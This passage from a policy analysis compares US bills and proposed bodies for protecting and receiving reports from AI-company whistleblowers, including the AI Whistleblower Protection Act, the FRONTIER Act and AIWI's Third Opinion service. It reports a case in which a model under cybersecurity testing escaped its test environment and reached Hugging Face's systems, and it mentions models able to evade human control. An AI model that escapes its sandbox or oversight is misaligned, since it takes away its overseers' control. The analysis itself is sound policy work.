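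The part that matters most to the engineer covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. She describes the test as good faith, but the bill's text is slightly stricter, because the employee's belief must also be reasonable.

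Read literally, this wording covers a company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger alone. If the engineer went to a senator before anyone else at the company knew what the model could do, the company could argue it had not yet failed to respond. The engineer would have a stronger case if managers had seen the evidence and let staff keep using the model. The act does not require employees to report internally first, but a dated email to a manager would help them show the company had failed to respond.

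The act also protects employees only for a "lawful act". Federal trade-secret immunity covers only reports of a suspected legal violation, so an engineer with no violation to report might break trade-secret law by giving a senator the company's logs, and then lose the act's protection too. A confidentiality agreement alone should matter less, because no contract can waive or alter the rights the act creates.

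An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Secretary and could seek a jury trial in federal court if there was no final decision after 180 days. An employee who wins would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The company could not enforce an agreement that sends such disputes to arbitration first.

The bill borrows this complaint procedure from the aviation whistleblower law. Under that law, the FAA receives a copy of the notice of a complaint, but there is no AI regulator to receive one. The bill instead directs the notice to the people named in the complaint, including the employer. If a dismissed engineer's complaint described a dangerous model, that description would go to Labor Department investigators, who deal with the dismissal, and to the company, which already knows about the model.

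The borrowed procedure also appears to bring in aviation's 90-day deadline for complaints. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but an employee must first complain to the Labor Secretary, so someone who missed the 90-day deadline might never be able to sue. Paul Somers lost his Sarbanes-Oxley claim against Digital Realty in a similar way. The sponsors could prevent this by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill.

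The U.S. Senate's *S. 1792* (2025) went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to its official text. On 5 June 2026, more than a year later, LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) still listed that referral as the latest action.

### The defence bill amendment

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to speed up passage by submitting amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy and authorises defence spending. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to those of the 2025 bill and consider it the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although they credit the amendment with adding that protection.

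Submitting an amendment does not guarantee a vote. The Congressional Record for 24 June, published by GovInfo, lists dozens of amendments to the same defence bill, each "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators can call them up later but does not commit the Senate to considering them. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has since described the defence bill as "almost done". If the final text leaves out the whistleblower amendment, its sponsors will need another bill to attach it to.

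The amendment would let an employee at a frontier developer report a danger to the Attorney General or Congress without having to identify a violation. That would be a large change for workers outside states such as New York and Illinois. However, it would not create a new recipient for reports or give the government any new power over the developer's model.

### The Great American AI Act and its narrower protection

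The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) combines protection for employees with a stronger recipient for their reports. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan wrote it as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. Section 113 repeats the Senate bill's recipients and remedies almost word for word, but its definition of an "AI violation" covers only violations of federal law. It omits the Senate bill's reference to a failure to respond to danger and its separate protection for reporting security lapses.

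A cross-reference in Section 113 might restore some of what the draft removes. The section also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the civil service law, one of which lets federal employees report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer could argue that the draft extends this standard to private workers, because the cross-reference would otherwise add very little. The company could reply that those paragraphs protect disclosures by federal employees and applicants, not by engineers at private developers.

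The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* supports the company's reading. It describes section 113 as protecting reports of violations of federal AI law and does not mention dangers. The engineer has a fair argument from the text but would be relying on a cross-reference that the draft's own summary leaves out. Copying the Senate bill's wording on danger into section 113 would remove the doubt.

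The draft would give employees more violations to report. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee in any job who saw the company ignore its framework could report a breach of federal law.

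The draft would also make CAISI a much better recipient of reports. It would establish CAISI by statute and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. It would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI would license private auditors and write binding rules for them, so it could reasonably be called a "regulatory agency", and employees could rely on section 113 when they reported to it. The US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who had opted in, could sue over matters reported to CAISI, seeking fines of up to $1 million a day or a court order.

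### The FRONTIER Act's incident channel

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which came seven weeks after the draft's date, kept much of the draft's system of frameworks, incident reports and private assessors but left out the whistleblower section. None of the bill's nine sections prohibits retaliation or specifies what should happen to an employee who makes a report.

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to open a confidential channel for reports of critical safety incidents. Developers would have to report an incident through it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that the incident had occurred. Any member of the public, including a developer's employees, could also use the channel.

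A person filing a report would give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and say whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. The Under Secretary "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and California and New York make the same distinction. The channel would have no deadline for a reply, unlike the EU AI Office's tool. The bill does not require a secure inbox through which officials could question an anonymous source, though the Under Secretary could build one.

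The Under Secretary would have to limit access to reports to staff who need the information. But state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, and the bill's wording does not exclude reports submitted by the public. This could help an employee whose warning the Under Secretary ignores, because a state official might read it. But an employee's description of a test that only five people saw could also reach offices across the country. The bill exempts private assessors' reports from federal freedom of information requests but has no similar exemption for incident reports, which would be exempt only if a general exemption applied.

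The bill's list of incidents suits the engineer better than California's because losing control of a model counts even if nobody is killed or injured. The engineer could report a loss of control if the model has already left its test environment against the company's wishes, but knowing that it could leave is not enough, because no incident has happened yet. Only large developers can use the bill's separate channel for reporting catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The engineer could still write to the Under Secretary as any citizen can, but without the incident channel's promise of confidentiality.

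### Money, investigations and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act provides no money for the new office, whereas the June draft named a sum for CAISI. Large developers would pay a registration fee, but it would cover only the registration system. To hire people who could read an engineer's logs, the Under Secretary would need money from Congress's annual spending bills.

The bill also does not give the Under Secretary subpoena power or a right to inspect a developer's premises. It relies mainly on independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that the Commerce Department would license. A "very large" developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would have to hire one. The assessor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and a developer that refused could face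 a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The Under Secretary could use an assessor to follow up on an employee's report. The bill lets the office order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident, and ask for the unredacted results and supporting material. At a smaller developer, the office could ask only for a redacted copy of the annual compliance audit, so an employee there would have less reason to expect that anyone could check their claim.

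An assessor might want to interview the engineer, but the bill would not protect what the engineer says. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not clearly cover it either, because a private assessor is neither an agency nor someone working for the employer in the usual sense. The engineer could therefore be at risk when speaking to the person with the best access to the evidence. The engineer would be wise to send the same information to a protected recipient, preferably before the interview.

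The bill's strongest power belongs to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would have these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision that the risk exists, after consulting the Under Secretary but without needing the Under Secretary's agreement.
2. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.
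3. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order lasting 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it on the basis of new findings.

A company generally could not challenge a provisional order in court before a final order was issued, unless it claimed the system was unconstitutional. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. A company could not treat these penalties as a modest cost of research, the way it might treat California's $1 million fine.

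The engineer would have difficulty meeting the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which sets the same minimum of casualties or damage as California does and also requires the risk to be present or impending. The engineer could point to the model's ability to act without supervision on systems outside the company, but the Secretary would want to know which systems those were and how the model could cause harm on that scale. The report would be much stronger if it named a hospital network the model could reach than if it said only that the model got out.

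The emergency power would also limit what other federal recipients could do with a warning. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal agency, or the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against a deceptive statement, because it would be acting on the deception rather than the risk. But a department that bought the company's chatbot and wanted to suspend its use because the engineer had warned of a catastrophe might be sued on the ground that only the Commerce Secretary could do that.

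### What an OpenAI employee could have done

The Hugging Face breach shows how the proposals would differ in practice. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI was testing a model's cybersecurity skills when the model used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems. According to House Democrats, two employees had already warned executives about poor monitoring. Suppose one of them had then gone to the government.

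Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the employee could have gone to a senator or the Attorney General with a good claim to protection. The executives' reported reply, that the tests had to move quickly, would have been evidence that the company had failed to respond appropriately. The employee would still have needed to describe a "specific" danger, for example by identifying the model, the test and the gap in monitoring. The senator could have questioned OpenAI or made the warning public, and that pressure might have been enough to improve the monitoring. But the act would not have given anyone who received the report the power to order better monitoring.

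Under the Great American AI Act, the employee's position would have depended on OpenAI's own safety framework. If the framework committed the company to close monitoring during tests, the employee could have reported a violation of federal law to CAISI and been protected for doing so. The Attorney General could then have asked a court to make the company comply. If the framework contained nothing useful about monitoring, the employee would have had to rely on the uncertain cross-reference to the civil service law.

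The FRONTIER Act would have given whistleblowers the most powerful recipient for their reports but no federal protection. A general warning about monitoring would probably not have persuaded the Commerce Secretary that a catastrophe was imminent. The Under Secretary could more plausibly have ordered an extra assessment, if OpenAI counted as a very large developer. An assessor with access to the test systems might have found the weakness before the model did.

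OpenAI could have dismissed the employee for that warning without breaking the FRONTIER Act, though state law might have protected the employee. California's section 1102.5 covers violations of federal as well as state statutes, so it would have protected an employee there who reasonably believed that the company was breaching its federal safety framework and told the Under Secretary, who is part of a government agency. An employee in a state without a similar law might have had no protection.

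OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. If it had kept quiet, an employee's grounds for reporting would have differed between the bills. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not require companies to report incidents, so silence alone would not have violated it, but the employee could have reported a continuing danger. Under the Great American AI Act, silence would have become a federal violation after 15 days, and the employee could safely have reported that violation.

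The FRONTIER Act's deadline is 72 hours, and the employee could have filed a report on the first day. That would have been the fastest way to get the facts to an official. But a report made before the deadline might not have disclosed a violation, so section 1102.5 might not have covered it. California's own incident channel has the same problem.

Passing the FRONTIER Act together with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would solve most of this. The Under Secretary would clearly qualify as an "appropriate regulatory official", so an employee could report a mishandled danger without waiting for the company to miss a deadline. Conversations with private assessors would still need separate protection.

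### State laws that the House bills would displace

Both House proposals would also preempt, or displace, some state law. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

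The draft exempts laws of general applicability, so section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and most of Illinois's Whistleblower Act should remain in force. It is less clear whether SB 53's protection for covered employees would. Those employees could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not the development of models. Their employer would point out that the ban applies only to frontier developers and belongs to a law about catastrophic risk. If the employer won, the employees would lose a clear right to report a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken, and section 113 might not replace that right.

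The FRONTIER Act has a narrower list. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning what they disclose about catastrophic risk, who audits them or which incidents they report to the government. The list doesn't mention retaliation or reports by employees, so SB 53's protection would probably survive. It might even become more useful, because the Under Secretary would be a "federal authority" with real powers over developers, and it is doubtful that CAISI is one. Large developers might still challenge SB 53's anonymous internal channel by arguing that its monthly updates to employees are disclosures about risk.

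The word "new" could also cause a dispute. A state could argue that its existing rules are not new. A developer would answer that the bill bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, so "new" means anything beyond what federal law requires. The developer's reading fits the whole sentence better, but Congress could easily make the wording clearer.

There are good reasons to want a single federal system. The June draft includes a finding that model development is important to the national economy and international competitiveness and needs uniform federal oversight. For an employee, the more persuasive reason is that no state AI law lets an official stop a model, and one well-funded federal office could attract experts whom three state offices would otherwise compete to hire. A developer would also no longer face different deadlines for reporting the same incident in California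 and New York.

Even with preemption, both proposals would let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' incident reports and sue over violations. The Great American AI Act would protect employees in states that have no frontier AI law, so an engineer in Texas would gain a federal right to report violations to CAISI. But a covered employee in California might lose a right to report some dangers that break no law. This could be a reasonable trade for the country as a whole if CAISI received the promised money and used its authority.

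The main argument against preemption is that employees would depend on one federal department. Without preemption, a state office with its own incident rules could still press the company if the Commerce Secretary did not want to act or the Under Secretary never reviewed reports from the public. With preemption, a state attorney general who opted in could sue over a breach of the federal reporting rules but could not issue an emergency order. States also could not write stricter reporting rules if the federal definition of an incident missed something important, as California's missed the Hugging Face breach.

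The timing makes this dependence more serious. The FRONTIER Act doesn't delay preemption, so preemption would normally begin when the President signed the bill. Developers would not have to publish and follow a federal safety framework until at least a year later. Very large developers would not have to hire a licensed assessor until a year after the department had licensed one that could take clients, so the Under Secretary might have no private investigator to send in the meantime.

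Suppose a new Congress passed the same text and the President signed it on 1 February 2027. New York's incident office would have been taking reports for a month by then. Under the developer's reading of the bill, the state could no longer require those reports, but the federal channel would not have to open until 31 July. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders immediately, but only for an imminent catastrophe.

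A developer that lost control of a model in March could then keep quiet without breaking a state or federal reporting rule, unless the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee in San Francisco could still write to California's Attorney General, but section 1102.5 would protect the employee only if the company appeared to have broken some other law, because hiding the incident would no longer be a violation. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state reporting rules in force until the federal channel opens.

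## Proposals for a designated recipient

The FRONTIER Act's incident channel would take reports from anyone, so an AI employee's warning would be treated like any other report. Since 2024, researchers and campaigners have proposed recipients specifically for insiders. Some would only give advice, while others could investigate a company or pass a warning to an agency able to respond.

### Advice before a report

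An employee who notices something odd in a model's behaviour may not know whether it is dangerous or routine. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024), published three months after the Right to Warn letter, proposed an informal hotline for such employees. A caller could discuss the concern before deciding whether to take it to a formal recipient, and would not have to accuse anyone or show that a law had been broken.

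A hotline works only if insiders trust whoever answers. *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, offered a one-person version of such a hotline. One reader thought the service should exist but asked for strong evidence that the author could keep information confidential, since callers would be risking a lot. The author admitted that he had no good way to prove this. Another reader vouched for his honesty but doubted that he had much experience handling confidential information.

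Good follow-up questions may also lead callers to reveal trade secrets. A hotline could reduce this risk by having a lawyer take the call first, since federal trade-secret immunity can cover some disclosures to an attorney but none to a volunteer scientist.

Third Opinion, AIWI's consultation service, tries to keep secrets out of the conversation altogether. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched it in December 2024. In *Launching Third Opinion*, the founders explain that they developed the idea with a former insider and talked to more than 50 people in the field over about a year. They feared that some employees might leak a concern just to find out whether it was justified. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) adds that asking friends or outside experts directly can be unsafe.

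AIWI's *Third Opinion* page describes how a question travels:

1. The employee writes a question that leaves out confidential information and anything that could identify them or their company.
2. They submit it through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The service stores no email address, so they have to log back in to look for replies.
3. AIWI's staff refine the question with the employee, usually in an anonymous call, and they agree on which experts to approach.
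4. Experts who accept the confidentiality terms send their answers to AIWI, which passes them on. Follow-up questions take the same route.
5. The employee decides what to do next. AIWI can suggest a support organisation that may hear confidential details under legal privilege, and it deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

AIWI gives the example of Tom, whose lab does not publish the results of its model tests. Tom first asks whether it should. AIWI's staff help him form more useful questions, such as how a lab should decide whether to publish and what other leading labs have done. Tom knows of two researchers who could answer them, and AIWI knows of a third. The researchers reply over three weeks, and Tom uses their answers to argue for a change in his team's policy.

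A three-week wait is acceptable for a question about publishing test results but much too long when a model is reaching other computers now. AIWI says it can try to go faster, but it does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. The founders also warn that a court might force them to hand over a conversation they have not yet deleted. A consultation is not a report to any recipient that US law names, so it adds little legal protection for an employee whose company finds out about it.

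### A whistleblower office

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose a central office for the whole AI industry that would receive tips, investigate them and reward the people who sent them. It would resemble the whistleblower programme at the SEC. A report would go through these stages:

1. An employee who is unsure can ask an advice body within the office whether there is reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken a rule.
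2. The employee submits a tip, either by name or anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform.
3. Staff sort the tips and investigate the promising ones.
4. If the tip leads to a penalty, the employee receives a share of it.

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the penalty than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the penalties are very large, because whistleblowers may give up lucrative careers and lose friends in a small, close-knit industry. They would keep the reward below the full penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, collect the reward and split the profit.

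Current penalties are far too small for whistleblower rewards to work. At the SEC's rates, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation of SB 53 would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer who lost that job would receive at most about six and a half months' pay.

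Rewards also attract bad tips. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as they rarely succeed, but an office needs enough staff to reject them. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics whom Beri and Baker cite estimate that 30 to 50 people sort these tips, so each would handle about 500 or more a year. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, but many would take longer to check.

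Beri and Baker would also forbid retaliation, ideally with officials who enforce the ban without waiting for a complaint. They suggest witness protection for people who receive violent threats. They also suggest S visas, which let foreign informants stay in the United States, for whistleblowers from abroad, such as a chip-factory worker in Taiwan who knows about smuggling.

The office depends on rules that others have to write. Its purpose is to uncover breaches of AI regulation, export controls or a future international agreement, so if an employee reports a danger that breaks no rule, the office has nothing to punish and the employee earns no reward.

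Even a report of a violation can go unresolved. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a channel for dissent that would have to resolve each concern, not just record it. A surrogate would represent the employee throughout, so the employee could answer objections and remain anonymous. She designed the channel for a government-run project to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks, but a whistleblower office could adopt the same safeguard.

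### The 30 cases

Beri and Baker wanted evidence about what makes people come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They excluded cases from before 1970. The 30 cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

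Where the sources are unclear, Beri and Baker give a range. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the higher figure also counts every unclear case.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
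| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Whistleblowing harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had to overcome fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had to overcome doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |

At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied worked for the organisation they reported, most of them as mid-level employees or executives. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Four people received death threats. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases, but only four people used a legal route that could have paid them. That is too few to show how well rewards work, so Beri and Baker rely on experiments and economic theory to assess them.

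Half of these 30 whistleblowers first reported inside the company, and at least 25 had gone outside it by their last report. The company may therefore already know who is complaining when an office first hears from them. An anonymous form helps employees who go to the office first, but those who have already complained to a manager need protection from dismissal.

Doubt that anyone would act appears about as often as fear of retaliation as a reason not to report. Ganz and Koch call it the main deterrent, so they want deadlines for a recipient to acknowledge a report and explain what it has done. On either view, an office that protects whistleblowers well but never answers them will probably receive fewer and fewer reports.

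The sample leaves out everyone who stayed silent and everyone whose reports had no effect, so it cannot show what makes a person speak up. Nearly all the whistleblowers had moral motives, but colleagues who saw the same fraud and said nothing may have had them too. Beri and Baker tried to record what such colleagues did, but found the information too sparse and imprecise to publish.

The focus on well-known whistleblowers also distorts the figures. Beri and Baker acknowledge that anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become well known, so 13 percent is probably too low for whistleblowers in general. The same problem may affect their finding about outside reports. An inspector whose manager fixes a fault after one email won't appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, but someone who goes to a newspaper might. Retaliation may also look more common than it is, because cases that end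 in dismissal get more publicity.

Beri and Baker cite a British study that also found whistleblowers moving towards more independent recipients. That study supports the direction of the change but not its size. Even if the two lists were representative, with a sample of 30 the true share of outside first reports could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

The cases also end in 2020, before ChatGPT turned frontier AI into a large industry. Most involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees, where a source is harder to identify than on a test team of five. The study gives good reasons to expect that AI whistleblowers will need protection and that many will report outside the company, but its data cannot be used to predict how many tips an AI office would receive or what share of the senders would lose their jobs.

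### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

A government coordinator would handle reports of dangerous AI capabilities, whether or not anyone had done wrong. The proposal dates from June 2024 and is based on a practice in cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw often report it privately so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. In AI, the report might concern a model's ability to help design a biological weapon, break into computers or evade human control.

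The report would pass through three stages:

1. A finder, such as a developer or an outside researcher, discovers the capability and sends evidence to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator, an office inside the government, decides which reports deserve attention and sends them to the agencies responsible for that kind of danger.
3. Those agencies, known as defenders, investigate further and prepare a response while the information is still private.

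If a new model could break into a common type of hospital software, for example, the defenders could help hospitals fix the software before the model was released to the public. An employee would not have to show that the developer had broken a law, because the report would be about the model's capability.

The coordinator would be much less useful when the danger comes from a company's behavior. Agencies could repair the software that a model had learned to attack while the developer kept running the model without proper monitoring. The coordinator could tell the agencies, but it would have no power of its own to make the developer stop. Congress would also have to protect employees who reported to the coordinator.

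Vague definitions are another danger. If companies cannot tell which capabilities to report, cautious ones may send the office more reports than it can handle, and others may send none. The coordinator would need to define fairly precisely how much a model can help with a weapon, or how independently of its operators it can act, before it is worth reporting.

Lawmakers have since proposed something similar for companies. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages* describes Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents.

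Seven days may be too long in an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a US intelligence system called CRITIC, which carries urgent warnings to the President and other senior officials ahead of ordinary messages. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. A coordinator could use a similar channel for the few reports that cannot wait, provided the recipient had the power to respond.

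### A reporting desk and a separate investigator

In American aviation, the people who collect confidential reports are separate from those who investigate accidents. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to a public database. The FAA funds the system but does not run it, so a pilot can report an error without admitting it to the regulator.

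Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. If they file a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes. It can subpoena records and question witnesses, but it cannot fine an airline or write a rule. The Transportation Department has 90 days to respond to a recommendation addressed to it. Because the NTSB did not write the safety rules, it can conclude that they contributed to an accident.

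A technical body such as CAISI could receive reports about AI. CAISI has no power over developers, which would be a weakness in a regulator but could be an advantage here, much as NASA's independence from the FAA is in aviation reporting. Its scientists could understand a report, ask sensible questions and notice when employees at two companies described the same fault. A separate board with subpoena power would then investigate the most important cases.

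A reporting system modelled on aviation's would need a different incentive for AI engineers. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, but these engineers have no federal licence to lose. They are more afraid of being fired or sued over trade secrets, and a regulator cannot remove those fears by waiving fines. The law would have to ban employers from retaliating and extend trade-secret immunity to reports of dangers that are not illegal. Waiving fines might work better for AI companies, which could qualify by promptly reporting their own near misses.

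The FRONTIER Act would create something like a desk for receiving reports, but not an investigator with subpoena power. Two bills from autumn 2026 focus on investigation. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, describes a second proposal, from November.

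### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried an investigator of this kind for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) with members from government and the private sector. Barnabi explains in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that the board was modeled on the NTSB. Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* lists its earlier investigations, which covered the Log4Shell software flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and a 2023 break-in to Microsoft Exchange mailboxes.

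The board had neither a statute nor subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate. DHS's draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have given it both. The board would first ask for information, and if the answer was inadequate, it could issue a subpoena with the approval of two-thirds of the federal members voting. Members from outside the government, who might work for a cybersecurity firm or a software supplier, could recommend a subpoena but not vote on it.

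The draft would have let any individual send the board documents without being asked, and nobody could have sued over that submission. But it did not prohibit employers from dismissing the person who sent them. It also barred the use of a voluntary submission as evidence in most proceedings, apparently to reassure companies. Read literally, that could have stopped a dismissed employee from using their report to prove that they had made one. A drafter who borrows this text for an AI board should add an exception for retaliation claims.

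Congress did not pass it, and on 20 January 2025 the acting head of DHS, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". At the time, the board was investigating how Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), Senator Gary Peters told the new secretary that the removals had significantly affected that investigation. By July 2026 the department had not re-established the board.

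An employee of one of those companies who had quietly agreed to help the investigators in December 2024 would have lost, within weeks, the people who had promised to be careful with the evidence. The department that removed them still held the board's files. A whistleblower takes the same risk with any recipient that one official can abolish by memo.

A statute reduces the risk but does not remove it. Peters attached a list of the department's committees and the legal basis of each. The Cyber Safety Review Board rested on an executive order, as did a separate board on AI safety and security. Congress had created many of the other committees by statute, but their members lost their seats on the same day. Peters had a better argument for those committees, because he could tell the secretary that the law still required them to exist and do their work.

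Naming an AI recipient in a statute would therefore not be enough. Congress could also give it permanent staff, its own budget and a rule about who may open its files if its leaders leave. Since the Supreme Court ruled against removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, Congress can do less to keep particular leaders in office. That makes permanent staff more important, because they can keep a promise of confidentiality after the person who made it has left.

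### Public disclosure as a last resort

Every official recipient can fail, so Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), want US law to protect some public disclosures too. They propose an addition to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would cover an employee or contractor in any of three situations:

- They have reported through an internal or external channel, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
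- They reasonably believe that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- They reasonably believe that using those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Disclosures of classified information would not qualify. The proposal covers disclosures to researchers as well as to the press and the public, so an engineer who consulted an outside safety expert could benefit.

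The conditions resemble those in the EU directive but are easier to meet, because an employee who had told only a manager could go to a newspaper after a "reasonable period", which the proposal does not define.

Gitau and colleagues argue that the present bill makes employees choose between staying within official channels that do not work and speaking publicly and losing all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, arguing that companies could innovate freely if their staff could raise the alarm when a risk appeared. This would place a heavy burden on individual employees, who would be doing a regulator's job without its powers.

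AIWI and CARMA have not settled on one view. In the same month, Ganz and Koch, two of the four people behind the proposal, wrote in their guide to good whistleblower law that they would not recommend protecting public disclosure in the United States because it is unprecedented there. They overlook the exceptions for federal employees and some school workers, and they base their objection on American legal tradition, not on any harm that disclosure would do.

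A company would have better objections. One is that a newspaper could spread a false alarm. The proposal partly addresses this risk by requiring that employees either reasonably believe a danger is imminent or have already reported it to someone who had a chance to check. But an employee who reasonably believes that the official channels are futile could skip that check. Congress could also require these employees to reasonably believe that their information is substantially true, as British law does.

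Leaked secrets are a more serious problem, because the exclusion for classified information may not cover a private developer's model weights or instructions for bypassing a safeguard. Supporters can reply that the law could protect only disclosures needed to describe the danger, and exclude weights and attack methods entirely.

The company could also object that employees would bypass officials who are better placed to judge. At present, no official can order a developer to stop using a dangerous but lawful model, so an employee could reasonably call almost any official report futile, and the exception would cover nearly everyone. The exception would shrink once Congress created a recipient with the power to act, because reporting to that recipient would no longer look pointless. A government that wants fewer safety warnings in the press could therefore reduce them by creating a good official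 alternative.

### The designs compared

The table compares the designs as their supporters describe them, except for the last row, which covers a legal protection rather than a new body.

| Design | Power to act | Expertise | Independence | Handling of secrets | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety hotline | None | Depends on who answers | High, if no developer runs or funds it | Weak, because callers may say too much | None of its own |
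| Third Opinion | None | Good, but experts cannot see the evidence | High | Strong, because it keeps secrets out | Anonymity only |
| Capability coordinator | Passes reports to agencies that may have power | Depends on those agencies | Part of the government | Shares evidence privately with agencies | Needs a separate law |
| Whistleblower office | Investigates violations that can lead to penalties | Has to hire it | Part of the government | Anonymous tips and secure systems | Retaliation ban and rewards |
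| Reporting desk and investigator | Subpoenas and recommendations | Good, if the desk sits in a technical body | Separate from the regulator | The desk removes identifying details | Needs a separate law |
| Conditional public disclosure | Public pressure | Varies with the audience | High | Weak, unless the law limits what employees may reveal | Retaliation ban if the conditions apply |

The advisory services are the cheapest and need no legislation, and Third Opinion already exists. They are also the most limited, because an expert who cannot see the logs can say what would be dangerous but not whether it is happening. The whistleblower office offers the best protection and is the only design that pays people, but it works only where existing rules prohibit the conduct. A desk and an investigator can examine dangers that are lawful, but they would cost more and would still need a regulator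 to carry out their recommendations.

Ganz and Koch say that before any agency invites reports about AI, it should have technical experts or ready access to them, a way to report anonymously, and systems that protect the whistleblower's identity. They also want the agency to publish how many cases it receives, how those cases end, and how long they take. None of this requires a new agency, so a state attorney general could adopt most of these measures soon.

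### The engineer and two of the designs

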